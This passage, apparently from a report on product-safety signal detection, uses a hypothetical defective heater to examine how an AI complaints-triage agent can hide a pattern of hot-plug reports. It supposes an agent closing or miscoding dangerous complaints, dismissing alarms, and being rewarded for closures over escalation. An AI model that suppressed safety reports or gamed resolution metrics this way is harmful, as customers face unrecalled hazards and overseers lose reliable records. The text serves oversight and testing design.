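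The method can't detect a problem that starts everywhere at once, so it would miss a heater that is equally dangerous in every town. It would help with a local fault, such as one caused by a warehouse storing its heaters in the damp. If a faulty batch were sold all over the country, the retailer could scan by date of manufacture instead of by place. The retailer also knows how many heaters it has delivered to each area and could use those numbers as population figures. Kulldorff and colleagues expect a scan that uses good population figures to perform better than one based on cases alone.

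### When a new agent changes the counts

All these methods assume that a report made today has the same chance of being counted as one made last year. A new triage agent, or an update to the old one, can suddenly make that assumption false. The table shows how the cumulative sum changes if a new agent records only some of the hot plugs that owners of the defective heater mention.

| Hot plugs recorded | Recorded complaints per week | Average time to an alarm |
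|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 | About 6 weeks |
| Half | 0.8 | More than half a year |
| A quarter | 0.4 | More than 20 years |

In the last row, the defective heater looks exactly like a sound one. A manager who had seen the count fall from 1.5 to 0.4 might conclude that the manufacturer had fixed the plug. The opposite error is possible if the new agent records twice as many hot plugs as the old one did. A sound heater's count will then double to 0.8, and its sum will usually cross the threshold within a year. The same will happen to other products.

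Health services have had this trouble with much simpler changes. *Issues in Building a Nursing Home Syndromic Surveillance System with Textmining* found that typical weekly counts more than doubled between the first and second years of a new record system, and left the first year out of its analysis. When a new telephone service, NHS 111, replaced England's NHS Direct in 2013, the surveillance team kept similar indicators but had to adjust the baselines. Elliot and colleagues warn that figures from before and after such a change remain difficult to compare, because the new provider may code calls differently and attract different callers.

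Dividing by the total number of reports can create misleading swings when the total itself changes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, UKHSA's daily alarm system for local areas adjusted for the number of people tested. In March 2021, English secondary schools began regular rapid testing, and the extra tests lowered the share that were positive. About a week later, testing fell back, the share rose, and more areas received a red rating. Simms and colleagues judged these swings to be spurious, and the agency dropped the adjustment and based its alarms on case numbers alone.

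A chat agent could have the same effect by making it easier to complain about trivial things. If every product's total doubled while hot-plug complaints stayed the same, the heater's 2% would fall to 1%, but the comparison between products would not change. *An Epidemiological Network Model for Disease Outbreak Detection* relies on a similar idea, that a general surge affects many series alike and leaves the ratios between them stable. During the 2000 Olympics in Sydney, emergency visits rose by 5%, but injuries still made up 21.5% of them, as they had the year before. That surge was small, though, and losing a larger share of some reports than of others would still distort the ratios.

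### Telling fewer faults from fewer records

The most reliable safeguard is to count reports at intake, before the agent decides anything. A simple program can search every incoming message for mentions of hot plugs, including messages that the agent will treat as questions or close at once. The retailer should keep this program unchanged when it updates the agent. If the agent's count then falls and the intake count doesn't, the agent is probably recording fewer of the reports it receives.

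The agent can still affect the intake count if it handles the conversation, since a customer who is offered a refund after one message may never mention the plug. The program should therefore count opening messages separately, because customers write those before the agent replies.

Running the old and new agents in parallel before a switch requires a large sample. Four weeks of messages would include about 160 reports of hot plugs, enough to show whether the new agent records noticeably fewer overall. Only about six would concern the heater, too few to show whether the new agent misses a larger share of heater reports than of others. But the retailer can also replay a year of stored messages, which would include about 80 reports of hot plugs from the heater at its current rate. This is an advantage of software agents, since hospitals that change record systems can't rerun last year's patients.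 A replay won't show how the new agent would have steered the conversations. To learn that, the retailer could assign a random share of live customers to each agent.

Alarms also need a transition to the new baseline. Salmon and colleagues suggest using the old baseline for alarms during a buffer period while the new sum builds up, or starting the new sum at half the threshold instead of 0. A head start speeds up detection of existing faults but causes some false alarms. In an example in Knoth's *pois.cusum.arl*, a head start shortens the average time between false alarms from 438 periods to 333.

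The retailer should log the date of every change to the model, its instructions, the code list and the refund policy, and mark those dates on its charts. Suppliers may update a hosted model without much notice, which is another reason to store the version with each report. If counts for many unrelated products change on the day of an update, the update is the most likely cause. The effect of a new agent is easier to see if the retailer introduces it in one sales channel at a time.

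Alarms for falls in the count are useful too. Salmon and colleagues point out that an abnormally low count can reveal a fault in data transmission, and in New York missing hospital data set off several false outbreak signals. A fall is hard to see for one heater, because a heater without the fault draws no hot-plug complaints in two weeks out of three. But a drop from 40 complaints a week to 20 across all products would stand out in the first week. If an agent dropped only 14 of the heater's 20 complaints, the total across all products would fall by about one a week, which nobody would notice.

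For a loss that narrow, the retailer needs evidence that doesn't pass through the agent, such as heaters returned to shops, repair records or insurance claims. If recorded reports of hot plugs fall by three-quarters after an update but shops take back as many scorched plugs as before, the heater has not improved. Online returns are less useful because an agent that refunds customers and tells them to throw the heater away will reduce both complaints and returns.

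## Deciding what must be escalated, and to whom

An alarm about hot plugs, a photo of a melted plug or a warning from a warehouse worker can help the retailer's customers only if it reaches someone who can test the heater. The retailer needs several ways to get such evidence out of the complaints queue, because each one misses problems that another would catch.

### Five routes out of the queue

| Route | Trigger | Catches | Misses |
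|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | One report of a death, fire, electric shock or melted plug | Dangerous faults, as soon as they do harm | Hot plugs that haven't hurt anyone yet |
| Novelty | A report unlike any earlier one | New kinds of failure | Familiar problems that become more common |
| Pooled count | A count well above its baseline | The heater's 20 hot plugs | One-off reports, and problems the agent doesn't record |
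| Random sample | A person rereads some closed reports | Mistakes the agent makes often | Small clusters |
| Objection | A customer or employee disputes a closure | Facts missing from the records | Customers who take the refund and leave |

One death is enough to trigger the severity route, even without proof that the product was to blame, since the investigator's job is to find that out. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out a similar fast route for drug companies in the EU, which must notify regulators within three working days of recognising an urgent safety problem, such as an unexpectedly high rate of fatal events. The guideline also warns companies not to overload this route with less urgent information. The retailer's list of triggers should therefore be short and concrete. A simple word search should check reports against the list alongside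 the agent, because the agent may misjudge severity, as the Swedish triage model did when it missed a third of serious reports.

A rule that escalates only new kinds of problem would miss the hot plugs, because the retailer already has a code for them. EMA defines a signal more broadly, to include a known problem that becomes more frequent or severe or affects different people. In 2025, its safety committee examined a new aspect of a known risk of the antipsychotic clozapine, which can cause a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. The review led to a letter to health professionals and new product information. By the same standard, hot plugs would count as a new signal if they began to melt.

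Whoever rereads the random sample should see the original conversations, not the agent's summaries. The FCA suggests that smaller firms listen to some customer calls and look for people who seemed confused or at risk of harm, whether or not they made a formal complaint.

Objections should go to a person, because an agent that has already blamed an extension lead may repeat itself. Employees and outside experts also need a way to raise concerns outside the queue. The US vehicle regulator, NHTSA, has a separate reporting channel for first responders who suspect that a defect caused an injury or death, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment*. A firefighter may know things about a fire that the owner doesn't, and the retailer's repair staff may have seen similarly scorched plugs before.

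### Why the agent should not be able to veto an alarm

If the triage agent closed 20 complaints on the assumption that heater plugs run warm, it will probably dismiss an alarm about those complaints for the same reason. This is the risk of letting the agent dismiss alarms it can explain, which will be tempting when there are many alarms because the agent has already read the complaints and can check an alarm in seconds.

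The agent can still help, for example by attaching a note that 12 of the 20 customers mentioned an extension lead, for an investigator to look into. But it shouldn't be able to close the alarm, lower its priority or change the codes and thresholds behind it, since any of these could amount to a veto.

Somebody has to dismiss alarms, and under EMA's guideline not every disproportionate count needs investigation. For medicines authorised for the whole EU, EMA checks whether the evidence justifies further analysis. A member of its safety committee then decides separately whether the committee should take up the signal. The retailer could similarly have an analyst check the data and a product safety manager make the decision.

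Until the retailer knows how many real alarms a different model would dismiss, it is safer to use that model to decide which alarms people read first than to let it filter them automatically. Automatic filtering is a reasonable idea, because a filter that removed 90% of false alarms and only 5% of real ones would save a lot of work. However, the retailer could measure the 5% only by having people investigate dismissed alarms. If five products a year develop real faults, a 5% loss is one fault every four years, so measuring it reliably would take decades.

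### How many alarms to expect

Suppose the retailer tests the busiest 2,000 of its 100,000 possible product-problem pairs every week. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, there will be about 20 false alarms a week, or 1,040 a year. Investigating them at two hours each would be a full-time job for one person. If there are five real faults a year, that person would investigate about 200 false alarms for every real fault.

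Ranking alarms by severity reduces the number that need immediate attention, though it doesn't remove any. If a tenth of the pairs could involve fire, shock or injury, only about two false alarms a week are urgent. The other 18 can wait for a monthly review, which delays them by about two weeks on average and about four at most. The ranking should reflect the worst plausible outcome, because 20 hot plugs would rank low if the retailer considered only the harm so far. EMA's guideline also includes how many people use a medicine, how vulnerable they are and whether similar medicines may share the problem.

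A second test removes many false alarms but takes longer. For the heater, a weekly test with a false alarm rate of about 1% would require three hot-plug complaints in a week. The table compares this rule with stricter ones, treating all 2,000 pairs as if they had the heater's normal rate of 0.4 complaints a week.

| Rule | False alarms a week | Average time to catch the defective heater |
|---|---|---|
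| Three complaints in a week | 20 | 5 weeks |
| Three complaints a week, two weeks running | 0.2 | 30 weeks |
| Three complaints in a week, then four more within four weeks | 1.6 | 9 weeks |
| The cumulative sum described earlier, with a threshold of 4 | 1.6 | 6 weeks |

Requiring two alarms in a row cuts false alarms by a factor of 100. But the defective heater sets off the weekly alarm only about one week in five, so it would take around seven months to set it off two weeks in a row. Allowing four weeks for the second alarm is much quicker, and using the cumulative sum is quicker still.

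The retailer can also confirm an alarm with evidence it already has, such as repair records or scorched plugs returned to shops. This may take only an afternoon. If the retailer finds nothing, it should keep the alarm open, because the agent may have told customers to throw their heaters away.

Grouping alarms helps when they have a common cause. One bad plug might set off separate alarms for heat, scorching and a burning smell, and an update to the triage agent might set off hundreds of alarms in a day. An investigator can handle either set as a single case. Grouping does little for unrelated false alarms. If the 2,000 product-problem pairs consist of 500 products with four problems each, 20 random alarms will usually involve 19 or 20 different products.

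Grouping alarms on the day the retailer runs the tests adds almost no delay, while waiting for related alarms to arrive would add a week or more. Grouping can also hide a second fault. If the heater is already under investigation for a bad thermostat, someone may file the hot-plug alarm with that case and never look at the plug. Each alarm in a group therefore needs its own answer.

### Alert fatigue

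People who investigate hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss real ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a related danger, that the activity of groups of AI agents may overwhelm human oversight before anyone can intervene.

In European drug safety monitoring, few potential signals are confirmed after investigation. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), software produced 14,555 screening reports on 2,799 substances that year for EMA and national regulators. EMA's own team examined 1,201 potential signals from this screening and from other sources, such as the scientific literature. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 from EMA and 27 from national regulators. EMA therefore supplied about one confirmed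 signal for every 36 it examined, although some of the cases will have spanned two years.

Of the 60, 26 led to new product information and 21 were still under assessment at the end of the year. Specialists can evidently find real problems even when most of their leads don't reveal any. But the figures measure workload, not how many real signals tired reviewers dismissed.

Drug companies had a much lower success rate in a pilot from February 2018 to 2025, when they searched the same database for selected substances. They sent regulators 61 separate notifications of possible signals, of which 13 were valid and one was confirmed. The industry saw little extra benefit for patients, according to Citeline's *End In Sight For Onerous EU Signal Detection Pilot*. One likely reason is that regulators were already screening the database, so companies could find only the signals that regulators had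 missed.

The retailer can watch for fatigue by recording how long people spend on each alarm. If they spend two hours on an alarm in a quiet week and ten minutes in a busy one, there are probably too many alarms. NHTSA's first screener was overloaded like this every day, with seconds for each complaint.

### Who should receive an alarm

A complaints team can rarely fix the problems it discovers. The FCA's *Understanding complaints root cause analysis* describes a hypothetical lender whose customers receive missed-payment letters and charges although they have paid. A software update has stopped the lender from crediting standing orders to their accounts. The complaints team could refund every charge and find the software fault but still miss the root cause, which is that no senior manager was responsible for the update. A mid-level manager had decided how much to test it when the project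 was already late.

The lender makes its chief operations officer responsible for such updates. It also contacts every affected customer and finds a similar fault in an update for its mortgage system before installing it. A complaints team would lack the authority to do most of this.

The retailer's alarms should likewise go to someone outside the complaints team, such as a product safety manager who can test heaters, see sales and repair records, question the manufacturer and suspend sales. The FCA recommends involving whoever runs the faulty process, because they can often stop the problem recurring. The retailer's heater buyer should therefore help with the remedy, but shouldn't decide alone whether there is a problem, since a recall might reflect badly on them.

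Every warning signal needs a deadline for review. In the EU, drug regulators should decide within 30 days whether a validated signal needs the safety committee's attention. If the committee wants more data, companies usually have two months to provide it and the committee has 60 days to assess it, according to EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026). These periods can be shorter for urgent risks, and regulators can act before the assessment is complete.

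Five months is too long to keep selling a heater that may catch fire. The retailer might allow one working day to respond to a severe report, five days to start on any other safety alarm and 30 days to reach a decision. If the manager misses a deadline, the alarm should go automatically to someone more senior.

The manager should be free to decline an alarm, but only with a written reason. A useful reason would be: "Other heaters get hot-plug complaints at the same rate. Reopen if this model's rate doubles or any plug melts." EMA expects organisations to record their analyses, decisions and reasons. Even when it calls a signal refuted, it means only that a causal link can't be established "at that point in time", so new evidence can reopen it. NHTSA's panel left no such record when it declined to investigate the General Motors air bags in 2007.

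Sending a report to senior people is not enough to make them act. In the FCA's review of 40 firms, some committees appeared to receive complaint data without discussing it. At one firm, reasons for complaints were recorded in the minutes of a meeting, but nobody acted on them. Other firms wrote action plans that gave each task an owner and a deadline, and the FCA found that these tasks were more likely to go ahead. One firm also sent its executives and risk committee a weekly email about systemic problems.

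### Targets that reward closure

Companies are likely to judge a triage agent by how many complaints it resolves, how quickly it resolves them, and how many customers never need to speak to a person. Closing a hot-plug complaint with a refund improves all three figures, while sending it to an investigator may worsen them, even if the heater proves dangerous.

Twenty escalations would lower the retailer's quarterly resolution rate by only 0.02 percentage points, too little for any manager to notice. But if the retailer scores each conversation and uses the scores to train or choose its agent, it will reward closing each of the 20 complaints over escalating it. It can avoid this by scoring resolution and escalation separately, so that an agent can resolve a complaint and still flag it for investigation without losing credit.

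Handling-time targets also discourage useful questions. Spending one extra minute on each of the 100,000 complaints would take about 1,700 hours of customers' time a quarter. Spending it only on the 520 people who mention a hot plug would take less than nine hours, so the retailer could exempt safety questions from the target without adding much time.

Beside the usual figures, the retailer should track:

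- the share of closed reports that include a product, a problem and the customer's own words
- the share closed with the cause unknown, where a sudden fall may mean that the agent is guessing
- the time from the first report of a problem to an alarm, and from the alarm to a decision
- the number of alarms past their deadline
- the number of declined alarms that the retailer later had to reopen

Turning these measures into targets can cause new problems. A target for the number of escalations would encourage the agent to pass on everything. A target for the share of alarms that prove correct would discourage people from raising doubtful ones, much as NHTSA's staff hesitated to propose investigations that their managers might reject. The FCA found that some firms seemed to treat finishing a root-cause analysis as the goal, and many didn't check whether their changes had worked.

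### Existing duties to look for patterns

Drug companies in the EU, financial firms in the UK and vehicle makers in the US all have legal duties concerning patterns in reports.

| | EU drug companies | UK financial firms | US vehicle makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Monitor the shared EudraVigilance database as well as other sources | Take reasonable steps to identify and remedy recurring or systemic problems | Send the regulator counts of complaints, claims and field reports |
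| Frequency | In proportion to the risk | Not specified | Quarterly |
| Who looks for patterns | Companies and regulators | The firm | Mainly the regulator, using the counts |

Since August 2025, all companies with medicines authorised in the European Economic Area have had to use EudraVigilance as an additional source of safety information, according to EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026). They no longer send regulators separate notifications of the signals they validate, but they must still report urgent safety issues. EMA planned to update its 2017 guideline in the second quarter of 2026, so companies should check for a newer version before relying on the 2017 text.

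The guideline applies to the whole process of managing signals, although it does not mention AI agents. It requires qualified staff, calls for clinical judgement and extends audits to work done by contractors. A company that buys an agent from a supplier must therefore still meet these requirements.

The UK rule, whose current wording dates from January 2018, requires a firm to have "appropriate management controls" for finding systemic problems "in handling complaints". It doesn't mention automated handling either, but it doesn't exempt complaints that software handles. A firm whose agent closed complaints without recording their causes would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable steps. The FCA also requires each firm to make someone senior responsible for overseeing its compliance with the complaint rules, and suggests in its guidance that firms keep records of what senior staff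 decide when they receive data on root causes.

Many UK financial firms are starting to use AI to triage cases and route queries, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*. The service, which settles disputes between firms and their customers, has received few complaints about this use of AI. This is weak reassurance, because a customer who gets a prompt refund cannot know that the firm has missed a pattern. The ombudsman has also warned that rigid or opaque systems may overlook unusual vulnerabilities, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI*. That concern is about individual customers, and a system could treat each of them well yet still miss a fault that affects many of them.

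In the US, vehicle makers must report quarterly counts of complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and field reports for each model, model year and component. They must also send details of claims involving death or injury. They must count a complaint once they receive it, so it shouldn't matter whether an AI agent or a person replies.

An agent could still remove a complaint from the totals by coding it under the wrong component. Chan Robles' *49 C.F.R. Subpart C*, an undated copy of the rules, exempts problems with components that aren't on the official list, unless the incident involved a fire or rollover.

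None of these three regimes covers the heater's retailer. Its duties under EU product safety law depend partly on what it has "reason to believe", which is a less explicit instruction to look for patterns.

### Signals split between companies

Suppose five retailers sell the heater, and each receives 200 complaints about it in a quarter, four of which mention a hot plug. At the baseline rate, each would expect one such complaint. Four raise the odds of a defect only about elevenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Together, the retailers have the same 20 hot-plug complaints out of 1,000 as before, which put the odds at 17 to 1 in favour of a defect.

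No retailer can do that calculation alone. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that interactions between AI agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. For instance, a retailer's agent might refund a customer and reclaim the money from the manufacturer's agent. Each company would have a properly settled payment, but perhaps neither would have a record of the hot plug.

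Regulators can bring such evidence together. In 2025, EudraVigilance received reports on authorised medicines from 1,174 companies, and about 64% of all its reports on these medicines came from outside the European Economic Area. NHTSA can compare manufacturers' counts with complaints from car owners, field reports, foreign recalls and reports from first responders. If a manufacturer miscodes reports of stalling, its customers may still describe the problem to NHTSA.

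The FCA also collects firms' complaint figures. According to its *Firm complaints data 2025 H2* (2026), which records 1.87 million complaints in six months, the regulator uses the data to highlight concerns about particular products. However, totals for a group as broad as insurance would hide a fault in one policy, just as the "electrical fault" code hid the hot plugs.

A shared database also doesn't help with reports that companies never record, and all five retailers may miss the same kinds of reports if they use the same AI model. Complaints that customers send directly to a regulator are therefore especially valuable.

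Confidentiality is the most common objection to sharing, and drug regulators have a workable answer. A company can see its own EudraVigilance reports in full. To read the written accounts in other companies' reports, it must sign a confidentiality undertaking and confirm that it needs them for safety work. EMA has also specified which personal details companies must mask or leave out. In the US, NHTSA's early instructions to manufacturers included a promise to keep data on complaints, warranty claims and field reports confidential, and the agency now publishes a de-identified version of the data it collects. The retailers would not need to exchange customers' names, but a shared code for each heater's serial number would help them find duplicates.

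Companies may also worry that looking for patterns will increase their liability. A retailer that learns of 20 hot plugs may have to act, and a court may later ask why it waited, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to discourage pooling reports. A legal duty to look for patterns weakens that reason, because not looking becomes a legal risk too. Separating a warning from an admission of fault also helps. EMA's guideline does this by stating that a confirmed signal doesn't establish a cause. That principle wouldn't protect a retailer that had strong evidence of danger and did nothing.

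Competition is a more serious problem for the heater than for a drug with one manufacturer. If retailers shared sales and complaint figures directly with each other, they could learn how well their rivals are doing, and one might use a preliminary alarm in its advertising. They could instead send their counts to a regulator or a neutral safety body, which would return only the product, the problem, and the combined observed and expected counts. For the heater, it would warn of 20 hot-plug complaints against about five expected, without revealing which shops had received them.

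## Testing whether the whole system still detects signals

If the triage agent wrongly dismisses all 20 complaints about the heater's hot plug but handles the retailer's other 99,980 complaints correctly, its case-level accuracy is 99.98%, and the heater stays on sale. To find out whether it would catch such a fault, the retailer has to use known faults to test every step from the customer's message to the person who can stop sales.

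### Why case-level accuracy misleads

A second agent gets 3% of complaints wrong, whatever the product or problem. It makes 3,000 mistakes a quarter, compared with the first agent's 20, so a retailer choosing on accuracy would pick the first agent, which misses the heater. The second agent still records about 19 of the 20 complaints about the heater's hot plug, and the heater still stands out because the error rate is the same for every product.

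Random audits have the same weakness. If an auditor reads 500 of the 100,000 complaints, the chance of seeing none of the 20 is about 90%:

(1 − 20 ÷ 100,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

In most of the remaining 10% of cases, the auditor sees exactly one of the 20, and it will probably look like a sensible reply to a customer with a warm plug. The auditor would have to read about 13,900 complaints for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. Reading the 520 complaints that mention a hot plug takes about as long as the random audit and includes all 20, but only an auditor who already suspects hot plugs would choose them.

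Existing agent benchmarks don't fill the gap, because they mark one report or conversation at a time. Four other measures describe the whole system:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of faults that set off at least one alarm while they are under way.
- Time to detection, as before, runs from the start of a fault to the first alarm that someone investigates.
- False alarms per period are the alarms in a week or quarter that have no fault behind them.
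- Reports needed before an alarm are the reports of the fault that have arrived when the alarm goes off. This allows a fair comparison between a popular heater and one that few people buy.

Researchers don't always define sensitivity this way. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) used the word for the share of outbreak days with an alarm, and separately measured the share of outbreaks detected. The Farrington method did best on the first measure. RAMMIE, a method that England's public health agency developed for daily counts, did best on the second among the methods with few false alarms, and typically raised the alarm two or three days sooner. It also raised false alarms on about 5% of ordinary days, compared with 2% for Farrington. The retailer needs only one alarm to start an investigation,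 so it should measure the share of faults detected rather than the share of days with an alarm.

Sensitivity means little without the false alarm rate. In *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, one common method detected 97% of a set of smaller outbreaks with a false alarm rate of about 5%. When a stricter threshold cut false alarms below 1%, it detected 27%. Another method's detection rate fell only from 100% to 94%.

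The retailer also needs a rule for late and missed alarms. *Can epidemic detection systems at the hospital level complement regional surveillance networks* treats an alarm that starts after an outbreak has ended as both a miss and a false alarm. Noufaily and colleagues gave each missed outbreak the worst possible score for speed, because leaving missed outbreaks out of the average delay would make a system that catches only the obvious ones look better than it is.

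### Planting a cluster of reports

A retailer with a dozen past recalls has too few real faults to measure any of this well. Animal health researchers had a similar problem. *Equine syndromic surveillance in Colorado using veterinary laboratory testing order data* explains that they found only a few usable outbreaks of common horse diseases and none of rare ones, so they added simulated cases to historical data, in sets of 1,000 trials. The retailer can do the same with a planted cluster, which is a group of invented reports of one fault mixed into real ones:

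1. Choose a fault. The retailer picks another heater model with no known defect, which draws about five hot-plug complaints a quarter, and plans 15 more.
2. Write the reports. Each invented customer gets a fact sheet covering what happened, when, and what the heater was plugged into. The messages differ in length, tone and spelling.
3. Mix them into a copy of a real quarter's complaints. The copy must not be able to send refunds, emails or notices to regulators. Only the test's organisers can see which reports are invented.
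4. Run the full path. The reports go through intake, the agent, coding, duplicate detection and counting, and any alarm goes to the person who would receive a real one.
5. Run the same quarter again with nothing planted.
6. Record whether the fault set off an alarm, how long that took, how many planted reports had arrived by then, and how many other alarms there were.

For the second step, the retailer could borrow the fact lists and automated checks that Han and colleagues used for their patient safety test. In that test, between 5% and 11% of attempts failed the checks. Experts who reviewed a sample of the finished cases rated them about 4.5 out of 5 for realism and about 4 for plausibility.

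If the agent talks to customers, the test's invented customers must answer its questions. The simulated records system that Han and colleagues used replied "unknown" to anything outside its list of facts, which stopped it from making up helpful details. Some invented customers should be vague, since the agents that Ng and colleagues tested had trouble eliciting a problem. It is safer to have people or a different model write the customers' messages, because an agent may find its own model's phrasing unusually easy to understand.

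Copying real reports avoids invented wording. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* describes a test in which researchers copied 2,787 unusual respiratory cases from September 2014 into the following March. Their system raised an alarm on the second day, after 152 of the cases, and raised no alarm in March when the cases were left out. The outbreak was very large, so the test provides little evidence about small ones. The retailer could copy old hot-plug complaints about a recalled kettle and change the product.

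### What to vary, and what to control for

Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) ran a systematic test of this kind in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*. They created 310 simulated outbreaks, with five to 50 extra cases over one to 32 days. They added each outbreak to real daily counts from emergency departments around Seattle, for four syndromes and from 183 start dates, which produced 226,920 data sets. They tuned six detection methods to raise one alarm each per 100 days when no outbreak had been added, and ran them on these data sets.

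The best method detected 54% of the outbreaks and the worst 34%. The best method detected 85% of outbreaks for a syndrome with about two visits a day, but only 28% for one with about 60. When 35 extra cases arrived on one day, on top of a normal 35, the best method caught them 84% of the time, compared with 55% to 74% when they were spread over two days. Jackson and colleagues point out that an alert doctor would probably notice the large, sudden surges anyway.

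Given these results, the retailer should not plant only large, obvious clusters. It should vary their size, wording, and severity, from warm plugs to melted ones. It should also vary how widely the reports are spread across codes, much as *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection* compares outbreaks in up to 10 postcode areas, in 10 to 20, and across a whole county. Jackson and colleagues added their cases directly to the daily counts, but the retailer has to plant written reports, because a number added to the count would bypass the agent.

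Chance alarms can make a system look better than it is. At one alarm per 100 days, an outbreak lasting 32 days has more than a one in four chance of coinciding with an alarm it did not cause. Jackson and colleagues noticed that some long outbreaks seemed easier to detect for this reason. The control run in step five corrects for this. In *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record*, researchers ran the same data with and without a simulated epidemic, and counted only the alarms that appeared with the epidemic but not without it. They repeated this 51 times, starting the epidemic in a different week each time.

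Somebody should investigate any alarm in the control run, since the real complaints may contain a fault that nobody has found. The retailer can also plant decoys, such as one customer who complains 15 times, to test duplicate detection.

Planting many clusters at once would spoil the test because the clusters would mask one another. A hundred clusters of 15 hot-plug complaints, for example, would raise the share on other products from 0.5% to about 2%, the same as on the affected heater. *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods* describes an earlier study that inserted 233 week-long outbreaks 15 days apart. If the agent reads each report alone, it needs to process all the real and planted reports only once, and the counting software can then add the planted records one cluster at a time. An agent that looks up past cases needs a fresh run for each cluster.

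Designers tend to plant faults they already have codes for, so someone outside the team should choose some of them, perhaps from other companies' recall notices. Suppose a heater's timer sometimes switches it on overnight. One customer complains about an electricity bill, another about a scorched blanket, and a third blames a child for playing with the switch. As with the ignition switch, these complaints are filed under several headings. Once the designers have adjusted the system to catch this fault, the outsider has to choose another, because this one no longer tests whether the system can detect faults they didn't expect.

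People need testing too. *Toward unsupervised outbreak detection through visual perception of new patterns* proposes showing people real data with simulated cases added and asking whether and when they see an outbreak. The retailer can send its product safety manager a few planted alarms a year. The manager should know that drills happen, but not which alarms are drills. Each drill takes time away from real alarms, and a coordinator has to step in before the manager suspends sales or calls the manufacturer.

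The test copy also contains thousands of customers' messages, so the retailer should use the same coded identities there as in its main records and delete the copy after the test.

### Reading the results

The results in this table are invented. Each row represents 100 clusters spread over 13 weeks, and the last two columns cover only the clusters the system detected.

| Planted cluster (invented results) | Detected | Median time to alarm | Planted reports needed |
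|---|---|---|---|
| 15 reports, plain wording | 88 | 6 weeks | 7 |
| 15 reports, one of a melted plug | 97 | 4 weeks | 5 |
| 8 reports, plain wording | 47 | 8 weeks | 5 |
| 15 reports, spread across four codes | 42 | 9 weeks | 10 |
| 15 reports, worded as polite questions | 31 | 9 weeks | 10 |
| 15 reports of the timer fault | 24 | 11 weeks | 13 |
| Nothing planted | 1 false alarm | – | – |

Across all products, the run with nothing planted raised 21 alarms in the quarter, or about 1.6 a week.

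Detection falls from 88 to 31 when reports are worded politely, which suggests that the agent files reports phrased as questions under requests for advice. To check, the retailer can correct the codes on those reports by hand and rerun the count. If detection returns to 88, the coding is the problem and the alarm threshold can stay the same.

These figures measure only whether the software raises an alarm. If the manager opens an investigation for 17 of 20 planted alarms, the whole system detects about 75% of plainly worded clusters, because 0.88 × 0.85 ≈ 0.75. Small tests leave a lot of doubt. A system that detects all 20 planted clusters could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%.

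### Replaying old reports in date order

Planted clusters depend on what someone can imagine, whereas a historical replay uses real messages from past years. The retailer feeds these messages to its current system in date order, lets it see only what existed on each date, and records when it first raises an alarm. The retailer should choose the cases and alarm rules in advance, unlike Jones and colleagues, who chose the cases for their vehicle complaint analysis with hindsight. They are sceptical of studies that randomly split old complaints into training and test data, because later complaints can then help predict earlier events.

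Old records can include information added later. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models to predict whether 675 cancer trials had run to completion. For a trial that stopped early, the registry's enrolment field shows how many patients had joined by then, although it looks like part of the original plan. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone ranked a completed trial above a stopped one 76% of the time. Planned enrolment did no better than chance. The retailer's records may have similar problems, such as a product status of "withdrawn" or a code for overheating plugs that someone created after a recall. Replaying the original messages avoids most of these problems.

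The model may also remember how past cases turned out. When Fezzi removed each trial's title and number, the models could still give the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of trials. Even without the enrolment field, GPT-5.5 ranked 84% of pairs of past trials correctly. For trials whose outcomes became final after its training data ended, it ranked 65% correctly. The later trials also differed in kind, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Similarly, an agent that remembers a famous heater recall could escalate the first complaint about that heater and appear better at detecting signals than it is.

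Anonymising names and using models trained only on text from before the test period, both listed in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), are only partial fixes. Fezzi's results show that a model can recognise a case without its name, and a model trained only on old text isn't the agent the retailer uses. Telling the agent to ignore later events doesn't work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent.

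Comparing a model's results from before and after its training cutoff is not a reliable test for memory. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models using only questions resolved after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, which helps them with events soon after it. Zhang and Stadie also prove that equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule memory out. They recommend looking for a sudden jump exactly at a known cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the outcomes. Even a partial memory that moves a forecast only halfway to the truth removes 75% of the squared error.

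The simplest protection is to replay faults that never became public or that came to light after the model's release. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) prefer the release date to the stated training cutoff, which they consider unreliable. They also found that searches limited to old web pages still let in later knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. The agent should therefore have no web search during a replay.

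### Choosing the reference cases

The retailer's replay also needs products with no fault, because otherwise an agent that escalated everything would get a perfect score. Drug safety researchers have a way to choose them. For *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) started with 975 changes to US drug labels in 2013 and narrowed them to 62 pairs of a drug and a newly recognised reaction. They then shuffled the same drugs and reactions into new pairs and kept 75 that the labels did not mention. If the retailer once had a heater with hot plugs and a kettle that leaked, its controls would pair the heater with leaks and the kettle with hot plugs. An agent that escalated every report about heaters would fail this test because it would also flag the controls. Some controls may have faults that nobody has discovered, which would make the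 false alarm rate look too high.

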